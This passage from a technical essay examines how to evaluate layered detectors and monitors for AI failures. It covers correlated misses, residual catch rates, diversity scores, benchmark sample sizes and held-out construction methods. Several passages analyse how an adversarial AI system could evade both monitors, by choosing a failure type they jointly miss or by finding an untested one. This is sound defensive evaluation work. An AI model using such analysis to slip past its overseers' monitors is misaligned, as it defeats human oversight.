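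The correlation also depends on how common each type of failure is. If a mitigation eliminated type B, 15.5% of the remaining failures would get past both detectors, compared with 10.5% if their misses were independent. An effective mitigation can therefore make two detectors' misses correlated when they weren't before, although fewer failures would get through in total.

Even so, layers can improve the worst case. An adversary could succeed 90% of the time against detector 1 alone by choosing type B, or 60% of the time against detector 2 alone by choosing type C. Against both detectors, its best option succeeds 30% of the time. Adding a detector can't make the worst case worse unless the developer makes the existing detectors less sensitive, for example to stay within a limit on false alarms.

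How much a third detector would help depends on whether it catches type C. One that catches 80% of types A and B but none of type C would catch 53% of all failures but leave the worst case at 30%. One that catches 60% of type C and nothing else would catch only 20% of all failures, but it would reduce the worst case to 12%. It would also reduce the average to 7.3%, compared with 10.7% for the detector that misses type C.

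A pair of detectors can have a lower average miss rate than another pair but a higher worst-case one. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of every type of failure, and together miss 9% of each type, whichever one an adversary chooses. In a second pair, each detector also misses 30% on average, but one misses 0%, 30% and 60% of types A, B and C, while the other misses 60%, 0% and 30%. Together they miss only 6% on average, but 18% of type C. The second pair is therefore better against accidents but worse against an adversary that knows to exploit type C.

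An adversary may not know them, and may not be able to produce every type of failure. If the system in the first example chose type C half the time and otherwise chose at random, it would get past both detectors about 22% of the time. Each attempt would also risk detection, and even if the system always chose type C, it would have only a 2.7% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This matters less if a single success could do irreversible harm.

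Developers can measure the worst case only among the types of failure they have thought to test. In a benchmark, they could easily overlook a rare fourth type that both detectors always miss, just as they could overlook the one-in-1,000 common cause described earlier. But a system that found this type could use it to get past both detectors every time, instead of one time in 1,000.

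## How can a benchmark show that a new layer adds something?

To find out how much a new layer adds, a developer has to run it and the existing layers on the same failures and count the ones that only the new layer catches. A general measure of how much the layers differ can't replace this count.

### A test procedure

A construction method is a way of producing benchmark failures, such as training a model on invented documents about its own misbehavior. A full test of a new detector has six steps:

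1. Choose a rule for combining the layers and an alarm budget, which is the highest false alarm rate the whole defense may have.
2. Run every layer on every failure and on a large set of harmless cases, and record each layer's score for each item.
3. Use some of these cases to set thresholds that keep the combined defense within the budget.
4. On the remaining cases, count how often each combination of layers catches a failure, and calculate the new layer's residual catch rate.
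5. Repeat the test on failures from a construction method that nobody used to tune any of the layers.
6. Compare the result with the best single layer after spending the same effort on improving that layer instead.

A mitigation doesn't produce a score, so the developer has to apply it, generate the failures again and run the detectors on whatever remains.

Excluding items with missing results can distort the test. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gave 30 language models the same 500 questions but analyzed only the 356 for which software could read an answer from every model. The models averaged 79.1% on those questions and 65.9% on the excluded ones, where they also disagreed more. A developer who drops every item on which some layer crashed could likewise remove many of the hardest failures. Counting a crash as a miss keeps those items in the test.

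Grading errors can also distort benchmark results. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found that an early version of the study's grading software had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points because the model gave long answers.

For a worked example, suppose the test set has 200 failures and 2,000 harmless transcripts, and the alarm budget is 3%, or 60 false alarms. The existing monitor uses the whole budget by itself and catches 120 failures. To add a probe under the any-flag rule, the developer has to tighten the monitor's threshold, and the monitor then catches only 108. The joint outcomes for the 200 failures are:

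| | Probe flags | Probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 55 | 53 | 108 |
| Monitor misses | 30 | 62 | 92 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

The probe's residual catch rate is 30/92, or 33%. But the pair catches 138 failures, only 18 more than the monitor caught alone before the developer tightened it. If the monitor had caught 4 of the probe's 30 extra failures before it was tightened, the pair catches 26 failures that the original monitor missed and misses 8 that it caught.

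*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) uses a similar split for weighted votes between two language models. It separates the first model's wrong answers that the second corrects from the right answers that the second overturns. The questions that only the more accurate model gets right always outnumber those that only the other gets right, and the gap equals their difference in accuracy. A weaker second model therefore has more chances to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Under the any-flag rule, a second detector can't cancel the first one's alarms, so it does harm only by using up part of the alarm budget.

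The last step is to compare the pair with a single improved layer. Suppose the same effort spent on better instructions would let the monitor catch 131 failures by itself. The pair still catches 7 more. But if the pair catches 20 failures that the improved monitor misses, and misses 13 that the improved monitor catches, the standard error of the difference is about √(20 + 13), or 5.7, so a difference of 7 could easily be chance.

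The developer should also choose the best single layer on one set of failures and measure it on another. Otherwise, a layer that was lucky on the first set will look better than it is. In Kim's data, a majority vote among three models beat the most accurate of the three in 10.0% of combinations when the same questions were used to choose that model and to test it. Choosing the model on half of the questions and testing on the other half raised the figure to 18.7%. The same bias can make combinations look better than they are if a developer tries many and reports only the best.

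### Why diversity scores are poor guides

A diversity score summarizes how much a group of classifiers disagree or make different mistakes. Calculating one usually requires the same joint data as the residual catch rate, so it saves no testing. It would be useful mainly if it reliably predicted which combinations work well.

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested ten diversity scores. In simulations where all the classifiers were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent, each score had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the majority vote's improvement over the best single classifier. When they kept every classifier at 60% accuracy but let the dependence vary from pair to pair, most of the correlations fell to about 0.52. They then built 14,700 teams of three classifiers that diagnosed breast tumors from measurements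 of cell images. There the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value, which they judged too low to be useful for prediction. They still thought it was right to aim for diverse classifiers, but considered how to measure diversity an unsolved problem.

One of their examples shows how a score can fail completely. Two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong. A score based on how evenly the votes split is at its maximum, and the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with another that is always wrong leaves the score at its maximum but makes the majority vote always wrong.

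Detectors can disagree because they pick up different signals or because they make random errors. A detector that flags 30% of all transcripts at random has misses that are uncorrelated with those of any other layer, and its residual catch rate is 30%. But it also flags 30% of harmless transcripts, and with an alarm budget of 1% it would catch only 1% of failures. A score calculated only from failures can't distinguish this detector from a useful one. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that agreement among monitors barely predicted the gain from combining them, because shared signal and shared error had opposite relationships with that gain.

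Disagreement also depends on how accurate the layers are. For any two layers:

average miss rate = joint miss rate + ½ × disagreement

Here, disagreement between two layers is the share of failures that exactly one of them catches. If two layers each miss 10% of failures and never miss the same one, they disagree on 20%. If two others each miss 60% and jointly miss 40%, they disagree on 40%. The second pair disagrees twice as often but lets 40% of failures through, while the first pair lets none through. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves a related result, that majority voting can't improve much on an ensemble's average member if disagreement is small relative to the average error rate. The ratio of disagreement to average error rate is 2 for the first pair and about 0.67 for the second.

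Kim found the same problem in 31,900 combinations of two to four language models. One score, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, correlated at 0.99 with the average error rate, so high-scoring combinations were mostly made up of weak models. Among groups of three, a higher score went with a smaller gain from voting (a correlation of −0.65). Adjusting for accuracy reversed this to +0.34, but a more flexible adjustment reduced it to +0.09. The share of questions that both models in a pair get wrong was the only score whose relationship with the gain never changed direction. More shared errors went with smaller gains.

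A correlation between two layers' misses is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ali divides it by the highest correlation that the two accuracy levels allow. For two detectors, Ali's algebra implies:

residual catch rate = new layer's catch rate × (1 − adjusted correlation)

The same ordinary correlation can correspond to very different residual catch rates. In the earlier example, where the monitor catches 60% of failures and the probe catches 50%, a correlation of 0.3 gave the probe a residual catch rate of about 32%. If the probe caught only 20% of failures, the same correlation would give about 5%. In Ali's tests with ten language models, the ordinary correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a pair of models gained from voting, while the adjusted correlation explained 67% on one of the three benchmarks. But the data needed to calculate the adjusted correlation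 is also enough to calculate the residual catch rate directly.

Even a perfect description of how layers differ can't show what a new layer adds unless the combination rule is also known. In another of Kuncheva and Whitaker's examples, three classifiers each label 18 of 30 objects correctly, and their errors are slightly negatively correlated on average. A majority vote labels only 17 correctly, fewer than any of the three. But each object is labeled correctly by at least one classifier, so if the objects were failures and the classifiers were detectors, the any-flag rule would catch all 30.

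Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that when detectors' scores are averaged and judged by squared error, more disagreement always helps, provided the detectors' average error stays the same. Suppose two detectors give a real failure suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the ideal score is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average score is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two scores. When each decision is simply right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answers. Wood and colleagues therefore advise balancing diversity against accuracy instead of maximizing diversity.

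Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten scores on two datasets and found that only two tracked the accuracy of majority votes reasonably well. One was the share of cases that both classifiers in a pair get wrong. Shipp and Kuncheva had expected this, because that score is indirectly tied to the accuracy of the combination. For two detectors under the any-flag rule, the score is the joint miss rate.

Differences between layers can still help when the layers are about equally good. Josef Chen compared groups of different models with similar accuracy to repeated answers from the best model. When each approach used three answers, the mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, though the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a second benchmark.

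### The limits of small benchmarks

A developer may test two layers on a small benchmark and find that they never miss the same failure. If the true joint miss rate is j, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent failures is (1 − j)ⁿ. The highest value of j for which this chance is still at least 5% is a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a benchmark contains 14 failures and two layers never miss the same one, the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is still about 19%. This result is weak evidence that the layers complement each other. If each layer independently missed 40% of failures, both would miss 16%, yet a test on 14 failures would show no joint misses about 9% of the time.

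With 56 independent failures, the bound would be about 5%. AuditBench has 56 models, but they consist of four variants for each of 14 behaviors. A pair of tools that can't recognize one behavior may well miss all four variants of it. If the variants always gave the same result, the benchmark would have only 14 independent items, and the bound would still be 19%. If results for variants of the same behavior had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would be equivalent to about 22 independent items by a standard approximation, and the bound would be roughly 13%. Running an audit 16 times on each model gives a better estimate of how reliably the tool works on that model, but it doesn't add any behaviors.

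The residual catch rate is even harder to estimate, because only the failures that the existing layers miss count toward it. If those layers miss 20 of 200 failures and the new layer catches 8 of the 20, its residual catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Narrowing that interval to about 10 points on either side would require nearly 100 missed failures. That means nearly 1,000 failures in total if the existing layers miss 10% of them, and more if they miss a smaller share.

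Estimates of the joint miss rate based on pairwise correlations can be too low. Josef Chen tested a standard method of making them on 67 language models. On 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), all 67 models gave wrong answers, but the method predicted 2.1%. The method was accurate for pairs of models and became steadily worse as the number of models grew. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation and predicted just 0.16%. Counting joint misses directly avoids these problems, but the test must produce enough failures to include some joint misses.

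### Testing on new construction methods

More failures from one construction method give a more precise result for that method, but they do not reduce uncertainty about the benchmark gap. Suppose a new layer's residual catch rate averages 40% across all construction methods, but varies from one method to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table gives the standard error of an estimate of that average, counting only failures that the existing layers miss:

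| Construction methods | Missed failures per method | Total missed failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 21 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 11 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 9 points |

Spreading the original 50 failures over five construction methods nearly halves the error, while using a hundred times as many failures from one method barely reduces it. With several methods, the developer can also measure how much results vary between methods, which is impossible with only one. Real failures don't come from any of these methods, so even a developer who knew the 40% average exactly would expect the rate on real failures to differ from it by about 20 points. This assumes that real failures are no more unusual than those from another construction method would be.

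The formula for failures also applies to construction methods. If a layer adds something on all five methods tested, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods where it would add nothing is 45%. If only one method is tested, the bound is 95%. These bounds assume that the methods are a random sample, but researchers usually choose convenient ones. Different methods may also leave similar artifacts, as two forms of fine-tuning might, so five methods may provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

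An experiment by Josef Chen shows how much question format can affect a benchmark's results. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions. No question was missed by every model, so the share of such questions that all of them would miss was probably below 3%. Chen then asked 79 of the same questions without the answer options, and all the models in this comparison failed on 10 of them, or 12.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version probably explain part of the difference, as in the test on Colombian law. Grading errors could also have contributed, because a panel of five language models graded the open answers. Still, the multiple-choice version alone would have led a tester to conclude that these models almost never fail together.

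A construction method tests whether a layer generalizes only if nobody has tuned the layer on it. Once a team uses the results to improve its detector, the next test needs a new method. The AuditBench results for models with strong concealment training come close to a test of generalization, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools only on models with the mild version. The seven training methods in *The Model Organism Lottery* would allow a more thorough test. A developer could tune on six methods, test on the seventh, and repeat with each method held out in turn.

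### What "catches 80% of the benchmark" supports

Suppose a paper reports that a new detector catches 160 of 200 benchmark failures. The paper's other measurements determine what we can conclude about the detector as an additional layer.

Without joint data on which failures each layer catches, a benchmark can give at most a range for what a new detector adds. If the detector catches 80% of 200 failures, it misses 40. If the existing layers miss 40% of the same 200, or 80 failures, the detector must catch at least half of those 80. Its residual catch rate, meaning the share of the existing layers' misses that it catches, is therefore between 50% and 100% before any thresholds are tightened. If the existing layers miss 20% or less, the residual catch rate could be zero, because the detector might miss all the same failures. If the catch rates come from different benchmarks, even this range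 can't be calculated. The detector might still be a useful layer, but an 80% catch rate doesn't show that it is.

Joint data from one construction method support a specific claim. For example, a paper might report that the existing layers missed 40 failures and the new detector caught 24 of them at the same total false alarm rate. The residual catch rate is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 75%. This interval applies to other failures made in the same way, but it doesn't account for the possibility that all the layers rely on a shared artifact.

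Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found this kind of overreach to be common. In 79% of the benchmarks, the only or main result was a pass or fail rate, and some papers presented such rates as probabilities of unsafe behavior. Yu and colleagues recommend calling them observed frequencies. Most of the benchmarks (81%) tested only known kinds of risk, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 34% stated which risks they left out.

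A benchmark's mix of failures can also differ from the mix in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times more common in a collection of real conversations, so by their formula, failures involving sexual content would be about 800 times more common in use. (Their table lists a smaller figure, which doesn't match the formula.) An author can weight the table of joint outcomes in the same way, because a layer that helps a lot with a rare kind of failure may prevent few failures overall. Severity requires a separate weight.

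Joint data from several construction methods support a stronger claim, especially if some of the methods were held out when the layers were tuned. Suppose the residual catch rates are 60%, 55% and 10% on three methods. The average is about 42%, but evaluators should report all three rates, because the low one suggests that the detector may rely on something that only the other two methods produce. They can reasonably say that the detector caught additional failures with every method tested. But with only three methods, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods where it would add nothing is still 63%, even if the methods are a random sample.

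None of this turns a benchmark result into a failure probability for real use. Yu and colleagues propose borrowing safety margins from engineering, by treating the failure rate on the benchmark as a lower bound on the real one and increasing it to allow for untested risks and changed conditions. This is sensible for most benchmarks, but it would be too pessimistic for one that is harder than real use. The size of the margin would come from expert judgment or from how much risk a field tolerates, because the benchmark contains no information about failures unlike its own. If developers confirm even a few real failures, they can run every layer on them and record which layers catch each one, which would give a first check on whether the margin is large enough.
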